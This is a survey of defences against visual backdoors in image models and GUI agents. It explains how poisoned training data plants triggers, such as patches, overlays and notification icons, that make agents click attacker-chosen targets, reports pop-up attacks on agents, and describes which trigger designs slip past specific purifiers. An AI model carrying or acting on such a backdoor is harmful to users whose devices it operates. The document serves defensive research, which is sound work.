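# Defences against visual backdoors in image models and GUI agents

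## What a visual backdoor is and where a defender can act

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a machine-learning model and that stays hidden until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In a visual backdoor, the trigger is part of an image, such as a sticker on a road sign, a faint texture over a photograph, or an app icon at the top of a phone screen. Without the trigger, the model works normally, so a user who tests it on ordinary images finds nothing wrong. Researchers first studied the problem in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. The problem now also affects vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text, and the agents that developers build on them to operate computers and phones.

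*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) starts from the fact that training a large network is expensive, so users often outsource the training or download a network somebody else has trained, then check it on held-out images. Gu and colleagues built a classifier for US street signs that would pass such a check, losing less than 1% in accuracy on clean images. But it mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor persisted after they retrained the network on Swedish signs, and the network performed 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

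### Definition and measures

Gu and colleagues state the attacker's two aims as conditions on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. First, the backdoored model must be at least as accurate as the user requires on the user's own validation images. Second, for every image that carries the trigger, it must give an output that the attacker chose and that an honestly trained model would not give. Meeting the second condition barely affects the first, because the validation images contain no triggers.

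The usual way to meet both is to poison the training data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, set out the notation. The training set holds N pairs (x, y), each an image and its correct label. The attacker picks M of them, far fewer than N, and inserts the trigger t into each image, which gives x̂ = φ(x, t), where φ stands for whatever operation does the inserting. Each altered pair is a poisoned example, and ε = M/N is the poisoning rate. In the simplest version the attacker also replaces the label y with a chosen label ŷ. Training then looks for weights θ that keep the total error small on both kinds of example:

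minimise over θ: Σ L(f(x; θ), y) over the clean pairs + λ · Σ L(f(x̂; θ), ŷ) over the poisoned pairs

Here f is the model and L is the loss, which grows with the gap between the model's output and the answer in the training set. An attacker who can only add examples to the data is limited to λ = 1, because the trainer weights every example equally. An attacker who controls the training can raise λ or write a separate loss for the poisoned pairs. The same formula applies to a vision-language model, where x is an image together with an instruction and y is a written response or a command, such as a click at certain coordinates.

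Two numbers describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. Both need to be compared with the results of an unpoisoned model of the same kind. An unpoisoned model sometimes produces the attacker's output by chance, and a clean accuracy of 70% is reassuring only if the unpoisoned model also scores about 70%.

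A dirty-label attack changes the label, which makes the attack easy to learn and, in principle, easy to spot, since anyone who looks at a stop sign labelled "speed limit" can see the mistake. A clean-label attack changes the image but keeps the correct label. For instance, the attacker might mark only images that already belong to the target class, so that the model comes to rely on the mark. A person who checks each image against its label then finds no error. Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of defences had been tested only against dirty-label attacks in the papers that proposed them, so much of the published success provides little evidence about the harder clean-label attacks.

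### What a trigger can look like

The oldest kind of trigger is a visible patch. A single formula, applied pixel by pixel, covers both patches and faint overlays:

triggered image = (1 − m) · x + m · τ

where τ is the trigger picture and m says how much of it shows at each pixel. Set m to 1 inside a small square and 0 elsewhere, and the result is a patch. Set it to a low value everywhere, and the trigger becomes a faint overlay across the whole image. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, a study of backdoor detection in phone agents, used an icon tiled over the entire screen at an opacity of 0.15.

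A warp shifts the image's own pixels slightly, as if the picture had been stretched, and adds no foreign pattern. The best-known attack of this type is WaNet, from 2021. Natural triggers are ordinary objects. *AgentRAE* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites sunglasses that cause errors in face recognition and T-shirts of a certain colour that make an object detector miss the wearer. Any of these triggers can be static, the same in every image, or dynamic, varying with the image.

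The form of the trigger largely determines which defences can work. Covering one region of an image at a time can expose a patch, but an overlay has no single region to cover, and a warp adds no object to find. When the trigger is an ordinary part of the scene, such as a pair of sunglasses, a defence that removes it may also remove something the model needs.

### Adversarial examples and pop-ups

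An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misreads it. Its maker computes a change that exploits a weakness already present in a model nobody has tampered with. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". A backdoor also lets a small visual change produce a wrong output, but the attacker trains the weakness into the model and can therefore choose almost any pattern to trigger it.

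Agents face adversarial examples too. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) compute image patches that make an unmodified computer-operating agent issue harmful commands when a patch appears in its screenshot. Filtering the training data or repairing the weights would be the wrong remedy for this attack, because nobody has tampered with either. Defences that alter the incoming image might help against both backdoors and adversarial examples.

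Pop-ups are harder to tell apart from backdoors. They matter for GUI agents, which are vision-language models that operate a graphical user interface by reading screenshots and then clicking, typing or taking other actions. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) inserted clickable banners into two standard test environments. Agents running on five leading models of that year, none of which had a backdoor, clicked the banners 86% of the time on average. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups, or labelling the banner as an advertisement, reduced the rate by a quarter at most.

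Newer models resist injection attacks far better, but some attacks still work. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried hand-written injections on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser, and none of 140 multi-step attempts succeeded. He notes that the high success rates in the literature come mostly from retired models. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used an attacker that learns from its failures and whose five methods include pop-ups. It succeeded in 20.36% of attempts on average across eight web agents. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026) reports a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 clicked a decoy icon.

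Suppose an unexpected banner covers part of a shopping page on a phone, and the agent taps the banner when it should have tapped the search box. Kou and colleagues trained a model to do this whenever their banner appeared. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested did much the same without that training. The screenshot and the tap could be identical in both cases, so neither the look of the banner nor the agent's tap on it proves there is a backdoor.

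A clean model's response to the same screen distinguishes the cases. Kou and colleagues therefore include a control in which a clean agent sees the trigger, and they do not take an alarm on an overlay, by itself, as evidence of a backdoor. A researcher who has trained both versions can make that comparison, but someone who has downloaded a single model usually cannot. The distinction still matters to them because replacing the model removes a backdoor, whereas a replacement that is just as easily misled would keep tapping banners.

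### Backdoors in GUI agents

To click on anything, a GUI agent has to find the place on the screen that a piece of text refers to, which is called visual grounding. For example, given a screenshot and the words "search box", the model returns the box's coordinates. Some agents use one model for both planning and grounding. Others use a planning model to choose the action and describe the target in words, and a separate grounding model to find it.

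*VisualTrap* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks the grounding step. An ordinary training example for grounding consists of a screenshot, a description of an element, and the element's coordinates. The poisoned examples keep the description but add a 20-by-20-pixel patch of random noise at a random place on the screenshot and replace the element's coordinates with the patch's. A model trained on enough of these examples learns to point at the patch whatever the description says.

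Ye and colleagues tested two sizes of the open model Qwen2-VL at a poisoning rate of 10% on ScreenSpot, a grounding benchmark of phone, desktop and web screens.

| Model | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, backdoored | Attack success, no backdoor | Attack success, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71.0% | 71.6% | 3.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.0% | 78.7% | 2.0% | 94.8% |

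The differences in clean accuracy are too small for an acceptance test to catch. The poisoned examples came only from web and phone screens, but the attack succeeded more often than average on desktop screens, at 96.7% and 97.9%.

The backdoor also passes to agents that other people build on the model. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean data for phone and web tasks, the resulting agents still selected the patch in 72.5% to 98.4% of triggered tests. In one example, the user wants to look up a MacBook on eBay, but the agent presses "Accept All" on the cookie notice because the patch is on that button. Without the patch, it would have ignored the notice. With GPT-4o as a separate planner, the attack worked on 82.2% and 87.5% of web screens for the two model sizes. It worked on only about 40% of desktop screens, which Ye and colleagues tentatively attribute to their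 higher resolution.

In this attack, the agent's stated plan can be entirely correct, so a monitor that reads only the plan can miss the attack. The click also follows the patch around the screen, so there is no fixed wrong output to search for. The backdoor can be almost entirely in the part of the model that processes images. Poisoning that part alone gave success rates of 93.8% and 95.9%, compared with 77.2% and 88.4% for the language part alone, and later fine-tuning on clean data does little to remove the backdoor from the image-processing part.

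*Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes VIBMA, an attack that poisons the data developers use to fine-tune phone agents. VIBMA changes only the pixels, by amounts too small to notice, and leaves every instruction and answer untouched. The trigger can be a static patch, a moving mark or a low-opacity overlay, but it does not appear in the poisoned images. Instead, the pixel changes steer training in the same direction as an example containing the trigger would. A filter that looks for a recurring patch or a mismatched label would find neither.

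The highest attack success rate was 94.67%, but the harm to normal behaviour varied widely. In the mildest case, the agent's rate of correct steps on clean screens fell by about two percentage points. In the worst case, where the trigger had to make the agent act on a question that called for no action, the rate fell from 93.33% to 68.99%. A buyer who knew how well the unpoisoned agent performed should notice a drop that large.

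In the attack by Luo and colleagues, the trigger is the app icon in a message notification, which the phone's own operating system draws. The attacker only has to send the victim an ordinary message, and different apps' icons set off different actions. With three icons as triggers, four agent models took the attacker's action in 90.19% to 95.87% of triggered tests on recorded screens, and their clean accuracy per step fell by at most 3.63 points. Luo and colleagues also showed agents without a backdoor notifications that contained malicious instructions. These worked in no more than 2.54% of cases on average, so nearly all of the attack's effect came from the backdoor training.

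The attack is easier to notice than it appears from these figures. When Luo and colleagues trained an agent to respond to more triggers, up to nine icons, harmless notifications from other apps set off an unwanted action in 11% to 25% of cases. They call this rate low, but a phone owner would see the agent go wrong on roughly one in nine to one in four of these notifications.

How much poisoned data such attacks need depends on the trigger. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) benchmarks twelve attack methods on two open vision-language models, using triggers made of text, images or both. With about 1% of the data poisoned, attacks with text in the trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time for most of the malicious goals tested. Image triggers were less reliable. A patch meant to make LLaVA-1.5 refuse every request had no effect at 1% but worked 99.3% of the time at 5%. At 1%, a blended overlay succeeded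 97.3% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 but 64.3% on Qwen2.5-VL. When the trigger combined text and image, the models mostly learned to respond to the text, and the image alone had little effect.

Small patches may therefore leave more poisoned examples for a filter to find than text triggers do. VisualTrap poisoned 10% of examples by default and came close to 90% success at 5%. The overlay result is a reason not to count on this, since poisoning 1% was enough for at least one model.

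### The points of defence

A defender can step in at five places between the collection of data and the moment the agent acts.

| Point | What the defender does | What the defender must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Finds and removes poisoned examples before training | The training set, and often a model with which to analyse it |
| Training | Changes the procedure so that the model does not absorb the trigger | The training set and control of the training run |
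| Finished model | Searches the model for a backdoor, or alters the weights to remove one | The weights, and usually some clean examples |
| Input | Alters each image so that a trigger no longer works (purification), or flags suspicious images | The image and, for some detectors, query access; others need the weights |
| Action | Checks a proposed click or command before the agent executes it | The screenshot, instruction and proposed action; some methods also need the weights and clean examples |

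A defender with query access can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Abad and colleagues call this the black-box setting. In the white-box setting, the defender has the weights, the training data and the training procedure, but doesn't know whether the data is poisoned. Everything in between is grey-box. In all three settings, Abad and colleagues assume that the defender also has a trusted set of clean examples, used to measure clean accuracy and as a reference for what is normal. This assumption is standard in the field, but a user who downloads a model and its test data from the same stranger has no particular reason to trust either.

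Where a user can defend against a backdoor depends on how they obtained the model. A company that gathers its own data and trains its own agent can act at all five points. A hospital that downloads finished weights cannot act at the first two. A customer who uses a hosted model over the internet can act only on the input and the action. Luo and colleagues list a compromised provider of such a service among the ways a backdoored agent could spread. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed start from a finished model, as the hospital would have to. About a third act during training, and few act only before training or combine stages.

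A defender's last chances to stop a trigger are at the input and the action, and defences at both points must handle everything that legitimately appears on a screen. Ye and colleagues suggest filtering screenshots for unusual noise and auditing clicks that land in unexpected places. They also note that a trigger can be an ordinary icon and that its effect can unfold over several steps, none of them alarming alone. A detector at either point also has a false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags, and even a low rate adds up over a long task. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean steps and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about one in seven clean fifteen-step tasks.

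## Removing the trigger from the image before it takes effect

Purification passes the image x through a purifier P before it reaches the model f, so the user gets f(P(x)) instead of f(x). A purifier in this strict sense treats every input alike and raises no alarm, so the task continues without interruption, but it also alters every clean image, usually for the worse. A detector leaves the image unchanged, so someone has to decide what to do after an alarm. Several recent methods combine the two by first identifying suspicious images or regions and then altering only those.

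Purification relies on three assumptions: that it can remove a trigger nobody has identified, that the model does not need whatever is removed, and that the altered image still leads the model to the right answer. The attack success rate measures only how often the trigger still works. Turning every image plain grey would stop most attacks but make the model useless. Some papers therefore also report recovered accuracy, the share of purified triggered images that the model gets right.

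### Simple transforms

The cheapest purifiers apply an ordinary image operation such as a blur. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, tested one that mixes a blurred copy with the original. The supplement to their paper gives the formula:

x′ = (1 − k) · x + k · Blur(x, r), with r = 0.06 · k · min(H, W)

Here k is the intensity, between 0 and 1, r is the blur radius, and H and W are the image's height and width in pixels. With their setting of k = 0.7, an image 336 pixels square gets a blur radius of about 14 pixels, and the result is a blend of 70% heavily blurred image and 30% sharp original.

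They tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B after training it to reply "You have been hacked lol." to triggered images. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, the blur left attack success above 98% for all six attacks. The faint sharp copy may be part of the reason, since it preserves the trigger too. The blur also lowered the score on clean images by as much as 41 points.

Other transforms move the image's content around. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture and pads it back to its original size, on the theory that a backdoored model responds to a trigger only at the position and scale used in training. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) tested ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. It takes about five milliseconds per image, and it reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch attack from 100% to 2.85%. A patch attack that included such transformations in training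 still succeeded 91.14% of the time. Accuracy on clean images, averaged over five attacks, fell from 89.36% to 65.30%.

Transforming a clean image can set off the backdoor. Zhang, Yang and colleagues combined mirroring, shrinking and random rotation, and in one captioning test the quality score on clean images fell from 131.52 to 72.38. When they investigated such drops, they found that the backdoored model was often giving the attacker's response to clean images.

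### Rebuilding the image with a generative model

A transform strong enough to break a trigger usually damages the image too, so later purifiers add a repair step. This step typically uses a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by gradually removing noise. ZIP (zero-shot image purification, 2023) blurs the image or removes its colour, then restores the lost detail with a ready-made diffusion model. SampDetox (2024) adds a little noise to the whole image to break faint triggers. It then locates visible triggers with a measure of structural similarity, adds much more noise to those areas, and removes the noise with a diffusion model.

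The trouble with such repairs is that a diffusion model produces a plausible picture, which may differ from the original. SemPurify, the method that Yu and colleagues propose, tries to tie the repair to the original content:

1. A separate, trusted image-tagging model turns the incoming image into a list of tags and a set of numerical features.
2. A blur or similar transform disrupts any trigger.
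3. A text-to-image diffusion model rebuilds the picture, using the blurred image for structure and the tags and features for content.

The tags help only if the trigger does not corrupt them. In one example, a patch made the backdoored classifier classify a church as a dog. The tagging model, which has no backdoor, still produced the tags "church", "tower" and "sky", and none related to dogs.

Yu and colleagues compared six purifiers on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. BDMAE, one of the six, looks for local triggers and repaints them with a network trained to fill in missing patches. DataElixir first tries to identify poisoned images, then repairs those with a diffusion model. The accuracy and attack figures are averages over five attacks.

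| Purifier | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Recovered accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.15% | 89.92% | 18.82% | – |
| ShrinkPad | 77.78% | 20.29% | 58.53% | 0.005 |
| BDMAE | 80.66% | 35.66% | 44.79% | 0.21 |
| ZIP | 81.25% | 6.61% | 78.79% | 1.04 |
| DataElixir | 86.25% | 34.37% | 55.73% | 15.29 |
| SampDetox | 85.65% | 29.44% | 59.05% | 12.21 |
| SemPurify | 83.71% | 3.18% | 82.57% | 0.51 |

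SemPurify lowers clean accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points and recovers almost all the triggered images. DataElixir loses no clean accuracy because it leaves most clean images alone, but any triggered image it misses passes through unchanged. SampDetox's results can depend heavily on image size. When the trigger was a faint noise overlay, the attack still succeeded 0.72% of the time on CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images and 97.71% of the time on Imagenette's larger images.

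The ranking also varies between studies. In *Beyond Small Patches*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) measured 88.12% attack success for a blended trigger after applying ZIP, compared with the 4.58% that Yu and colleagues had measured. They used a different ten-class set of ImageNet photographs at the same resolution, a different classifier and twice the poisoning rate.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, TRIM, repaints only the parts of the image that appear to drive the prediction. A general-purpose segmentation model divides the image into regions, and TRIM skips any that cover more than a quarter of it, since those are probably the main object or the background. It then repaints each remaining region in turn and reruns the classifier. If the prediction changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. Finally, it repaints all the marked regions together. TRIM also reuses information from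 earlier images, so after 1,000 photographs only 28% of regions still needed repainting.

On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced average attack success from 97.94% to 3.77% and lowered clean accuracy by six points. On the ImageNet photographs, attack success fell from 78.45% to 5.06% and clean accuracy fell by about five points. The 78.45% average includes one attack that succeeded only 10.46% of the time before the defence was applied. The main comparison uses triggers of 3 by 3 pixels, so the good results on blended triggers may not carry over to an overlay that covers the whole image.

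TRIM did worst against triggers that change with each image, where 16.34% of attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded. It can also miss two triggers when either is enough to cause the attack, because painting over just one leaves the prediction unchanged. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that repainting takes a little over seven seconds per photograph, with about fifty regions to check. They also report 5.87 seconds for a single diffusion repaint, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure unless the regions are processed together. A classical repainting algorithm takes 0.02 seconds but gives a cruder result.

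### Object detectors

An object detector has to find and label every object in a scene, so a purifier that preserves one main subject is of limited use. In *ODPure*, Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied ZIP to a detector trained on COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. ZIP reduced attack success from 94.6% to 2.8%, but the detector's mean average precision, a score for finding and labelling objects, fell from 52.8% to 30.6%.

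ODPure makes 45 damaged copies of each image, using fifteen kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths. A diffusion model restores every copy, and the detector runs on all of them. ODPure then groups nearby boxes that have the same label, discards any group with too few members, and keeps the most confident box from each remaining group. The idea is that the detector finds real objects in copy after copy, whereas a trigger survives only some kinds of damage.

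How well ODPure works depends on the attacker's goal. When the trigger made the detector report an object that wasn't there, ODPure reduced attack success to 0.0% on both detectors and both datasets that Zeng and colleagues tried. When the trigger made real objects disappear, between 18.9% and 28.0% of attacks still worked. When it made the detector mislabel objects, about 2% of attacks still worked on the YOLO detector and 16% to 17% on Faster R-CNN. Precision stayed within about three points of the clean level throughout. It sometimes rose above that level, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the diffusion model repairing flaws in the original photographs.

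Most of this protection seems to come from the diffusion repair. On COCO, the disappearance attack still succeeded 94.5% of the time when the defence voted over damaged copies without repairing them. Using a single kind of blur followed by repair lowered that to 30.0%, and using the full set of 45 copies lowered it only slightly further, to 25.4%. On the other dataset, the extra copies helped more, lowering attack success from 37.4% to 20.8%. The procedure takes about 15 seconds per image, which Zeng and colleagues consider practical for offline audits and checks in the cloud. They propose faster diffusion models for use on board a vehicle.

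### Suppressing visual tokens inside the model

A vision-language model converts an image into a sequence of visual tokens, vectors that each represent a small area of the image, and feeds them to a language model along with the words of the question. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the next word of the answer. A defender with access to the model's internals can block particular visual tokens instead of editing the pixels.

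Zhang, Yang and colleagues developed this approach after finding that changing the pixels did little against backdoors in LLaVA. Spreading the model's attention evenly over the image stopped the backdoor, even with the trigger's pixels intact. In a normal answer, the model's middle layers attend mostly to the question. When a trigger was present, attention shifted sharply from the question to the image, especially the triggered area, an effect the researchers call "attention stealing".

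Their method, CleanSight, measures the shift as a ratio. For each attention head h (one of several parallel attention calculations) in layer l, it computes

S(l, h) = total attention to visual tokens ÷ total attention to the question's tokens

It collects these ratios from three middle layers into a list s. From 200 clean examples it learns the usual mean μ and standard deviation σ of each ratio, and then scores a new input by its distance from normal:

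d = ‖(s − μ) / σ‖

If d exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean scores, CleanSight blocks, in all later layers, every visual token that receives attention above a small threshold from at least one head.

CleanSight is therefore a detector followed by a purifier, and the detector does a lot to preserve accuracy. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the detector and blocked tokens in every input, the clean score on VQAv2 fell by 9 to 14 points. With the detector, the clean score changed by at most 2.5 points for the four general-purpose attacks, and attack success was 0% for all four. Against the same attacks, the success rate was at least 94% with SampDetox and between 7% and 85% with ZIP. The choice of tokens also matters, since blocking 90% of them at random left attack success at almost 100%.

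CleanSight wrongly flagged between 2% and 5% of clean inputs in one set of tests, but these false alarms did little harm because the model still answered the questions, with part of the image blocked. CleanSight also worked on Qwen3-VL, a newer model family, in four sizes up to 32 billion parameters.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared CleanSight with PurMM, another attention-guided purifier from 2026. Both reduced the success rate of a simple patch attack to 0%. TrojVLM, an attack designed for vision-language models, still succeeded 50.0% of the time against PurMM and 11.7% against CleanSight. It inserts the attacker's phrase at a random place in an otherwise correct caption, and Yang and colleagues argue that this subtler anomaly is harder to catch one query at a time. The CleanSight paper had reported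 a success rate below 5% for the same attack. The two papers share several authors, so the higher figure does not come from a hostile test, although the later paper promotes OrthoPurify, a rival method that repairs the model's weights.

In the same comparison, OrthoPurify's one-off repair takes less computing time than PurMM after 16 queries and less than CleanSight after 68, so PurMM adds roughly four times as much computing time per query as CleanSight.

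Wan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models*, use token suppression to clean up training data. Their target is a less common kind of vision-language model that starts with a fully masked answer and fills in the words over several rounds. Such a model already copes with masks, so it can also accept an image with some visual tokens masked. Their method, DiSP, scores each visual token i by

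sᵢ = ½ · Δeᵢᵀ Jᵢᵀ F Jᵢ Δeᵢ

where Δeᵢ is the difference between the token's vector and the mask's, Jᵢ describes how the model's output scores respond to that token, and F converts changes in those scores into changes in probabilities. The result approximates how far the first round of predictions would shift if the token disappeared. DiSP masks the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of tokens, depending on the model, and runs the backdoored model on its own training images. It replaces every training answer with the new one and fine-tunes the model on the result.

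On LLaDA-V, one of the two models tested, DiSP reduced attack success from between 92.5% and 98.5% to 1% or less, with almost no change in clean performance. Masking tokens at random left attack success at 88% or higher. DiSP masks tokens only while preparing the data, so it adds no overhead to users' queries. Masking 45% of the tokens in every query instead would have noticeably reduced performance, leaving the model with only about 90% of its normal score on a general benchmark.

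### How well the assumptions hold

None of these purifiers needs an example of the trigger, but each relies on an assumption about it. ShrinkPad assumes that changing the trigger's position or size weakens it, and TRIM assumes that the trigger is confined to a small region. CleanSight looks for unusual attention, and diffusion repair works best when the trigger does not resemble ordinary image content. An attacker has a good chance of getting past a purifier by choosing a trigger that doesn't fit its assumption.

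ODPure, which uses a diffusion model to purify images, was less effective when the trigger was a plain white square. Attack success after purification was between 24.4% and 72.6%. Zeng and colleagues tested this trigger because a flat patch has no fine texture for blur or noise to destroy, and the diffusion model may treat what remains as part of the scene.

*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to create an invisible trigger. Purification with DataElixir lowered the attack's success rate from 98.27% to 78.28% on a small version of CIFAR-10, from 72.44% to 51.20% on ImageNet photographs, and from 97.56% to 81.50% on celebrity faces. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, DataElixir had reduced the success rate of older triggers on CIFAR-10 to an average of 1.32%. Purification may preserve the invisible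 trigger because a trigger made by one diffusion model already resembles the content that another produces.

CleanSight has held up better. Its supplement describes attackers who knew the method and trained their backdoors to keep the attention ratios normal or to spread attention evenly over the image. At most 7.4% of their attacks succeeded. Zhang, Yang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor cannot work without redirecting attention to the trigger. However, TrojVLM succeeded more often than that in the later comparison, even though it was not designed to evade CleanSight, which is a reason for some caution.

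How much purification harms a model's performance on clean images depends on the task. SemPurify reduced clean accuracy only slightly on Imagenette, whose classes are easy to tell apart, but on German traffic signs accuracy fell from 98.08% to 90.81% with SemPurify and to 51.94% with SampDetox. Signs often differ only in a digit or a small symbol, and noise destroys that sort of detail. In a test on a model that enlarges images, SemPurify reduced the similarity between the clean output and the true picture from 0.89 to 0.78, and the other purifiers did worse.

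A repair that uses less of the original image can keep less of the trigger. When Yu and colleagues guided SemPurify's repair with the tags alone, the success rate of attacks using a patch trigger fell from 0.99% to 0.16%, but clean accuracy fell from 83.18% to 68.84%.

Stopping the attack doesn't guarantee the right answer either. On the traffic signs, DataElixir reduced the success of a patch attack to 2.49%, but the classifier then identified only 41.73% of the triggered signs correctly. For a driver, a stop sign misread as some other sign is hardly better than one misread as the sign the attacker chose. Wan and colleagues found a related problem when defending against an attack that makes a model refuse to answer. Masking 75% of the visual tokens left so little of the image that the model sometimes refused anyway.

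### Screenshots and notifications

The experiments above all used photographs, traffic signs or street scenes, and none used a screenshot or a GUI agent. There are several reasons to expect worse results on a phone or computer screen.

Small text is one problem for these defences on screenshots. On a phone screenshot 1,080 pixels wide, the blur formula gives a radius of about 45 pixels, roughly the height of a line of ordinary text. Both the words and the trigger would remain only as a pale copy at 30% strength. A diffusion model could sharpen the letters again, but it might produce a crisp but wrong digit in a price or an account number. Mirroring and rotation make text harder to read. They also move every button, so the defender would have to convert the agent's click back to the original coordinates.

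Selective methods may instead mistake a legitimate button for a trigger. TRIM treats a small region as suspicious if painting over it changes the model's output, but the button that the agent should press is also a small region, and painting over it should change the output too. CleanSight would need clean screenshots to learn normal attention, and it is unclear how much the attention needed to click a specific button differs from attention stealing. When the trigger sits on top of a button, as in the cookie-notice example from Ye and colleagues, blocking the trigger's tokens may also hide the button. That would be a problem for a user who needed to accept the notice, though not for one who wanted to ignore it.

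At the speeds measured on photographs, SemPurify would also add about eight seconds to a fifteen-step task, and ODPure nearly four minutes. The delay could be much greater on a phone screenshot of 1,080 by 1,920 pixels, which has about 32 times as many pixels as the images in the SemPurify timing test. The defender could shrink the screenshot to reduce the delay, but would again lose small text.

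Triggers that belong on the screen are the hardest to purify. The attack by Luo and colleagues uses a genuine app icon in a notification, and a good purifier should preserve genuine icons. The closest test among these experiments used a Poké Ball sticker, which Zeng and colleagues chose to see whether ODPure would restore a recognisable object. Attack success rates after purification ranged from 6.7% to 46.0% and were mostly higher than with their standard chequered patch.

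A defender could instead cover all notifications before the agent sees the screen. Luo and colleagues object that this also removes information the agent may need for legitimate work. An agent logging in to a bank, for example, may have to read a one-time code from a notification. Covering only the dangerous icons would avoid this problem, but the defender would have to know which icons are triggers. The defender could also hide notifications except when a task requires them, but the agent would still be exposed during those tasks.

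## Detecting a triggered image by how a classifier's prediction reacts to changes

A defender can run the model on both the original image and a blurred or brightened copy, compare the predictions, and use the original for the task if nothing looks wrong. Most detectors of this kind exploit the trigger's strength. An attacker wants a trigger that works on almost any image, so it has to affect the prediction more than everything else in the picture does. Changing the rest of the picture should therefore shift the prediction for a clean image but not for a triggered one. Researchers developed these detectors for classifiers, which give each possible class a probability.

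### Blending in other images

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, make N copies of an incoming image and blend each with a different clean picture. The model classifies every blend, and STRIP measures how uncertain it is, using entropy:

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

Here yᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i for the nth blend, and H is the average entropy over the blends. With three classes, a blend made from a clean image might get the probabilities (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), for an entropy of 0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. A blend that contains a trigger might get (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), for an entropy of about 0.03 + 0.07 + 0.07, or roughly 0.16 bits. STRIP flags an image when its average entropy falls below a threshold.

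The formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend, not how much the predictions differ between blends. STRIP would therefore wrongly flag a clean image if the model gave a confident but different prediction for every blend.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean images. In one test on CIFAR-10, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30, so a threshold of 0.28 gave a false-positive rate of 1%. At that threshold, STRIP caught all 2,000 triggered images. With a small square trigger on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of triggered images at the same false-positive rate. Ten blends per image were enough on traffic signs, and the check took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

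Gao and colleagues acknowledged that STRIP could miss source-specific triggers, which work only on images from certain classes. *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) later reported further gaps. It measured STRIP's AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.989 against an ordinary patch, but 0.475 against WaNet's warps and 0.498 against ISSBA, which adds a different faint pattern to each image. STRIP is still the second most common baseline in the papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, so outperforming it may not be much of an achievement for a new detector.

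### Corruption, brightness and scaled parameters

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes TeCo, which needs only the predicted label, whereas STRIP needs clean images and the model's probabilities. TeCo applies fifteen kinds of corruption, such as random noise, to the image at five levels of severity. For each kind, it records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these fifteen numbers.

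Unlike STRIP, which checks whether a prediction is unusually stable, TeCo checks whether its robustness varies between types of corruption. Most corruptions affect the prediction for a clean image at similar severity levels, but a trigger may withstand one type at full strength and fail under a mild form of another. With four corruptions, a clean image might give the levels 3, 3, 4 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.43, while a triggered image might give 1, 6, 6 and 2, with a standard deviation of 2.28.

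Liu and colleagues reported that TeCo achieved an average AUROC of 0.94 across seven attacks and five datasets. However, the defender has no triggered images to use in choosing a threshold. With a fixed threshold of 1, TeCo classified about 79% of images correctly. It can also require up to 75 altered copies of each image.

SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, cutting off any value that exceeds the maximum. Its score is the share of these brightened copies that keep the original label:

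SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which C(n · x) = C(x)) / (number of factors)

where C gives the predicted label. If four of the five copies keep their label, the score is 0.8. A high score suggests a trigger. On CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.928 without any clean images and 0.933 with some. The version that uses clean images corrects for classes whose ordinary pictures keep their label when brightened.

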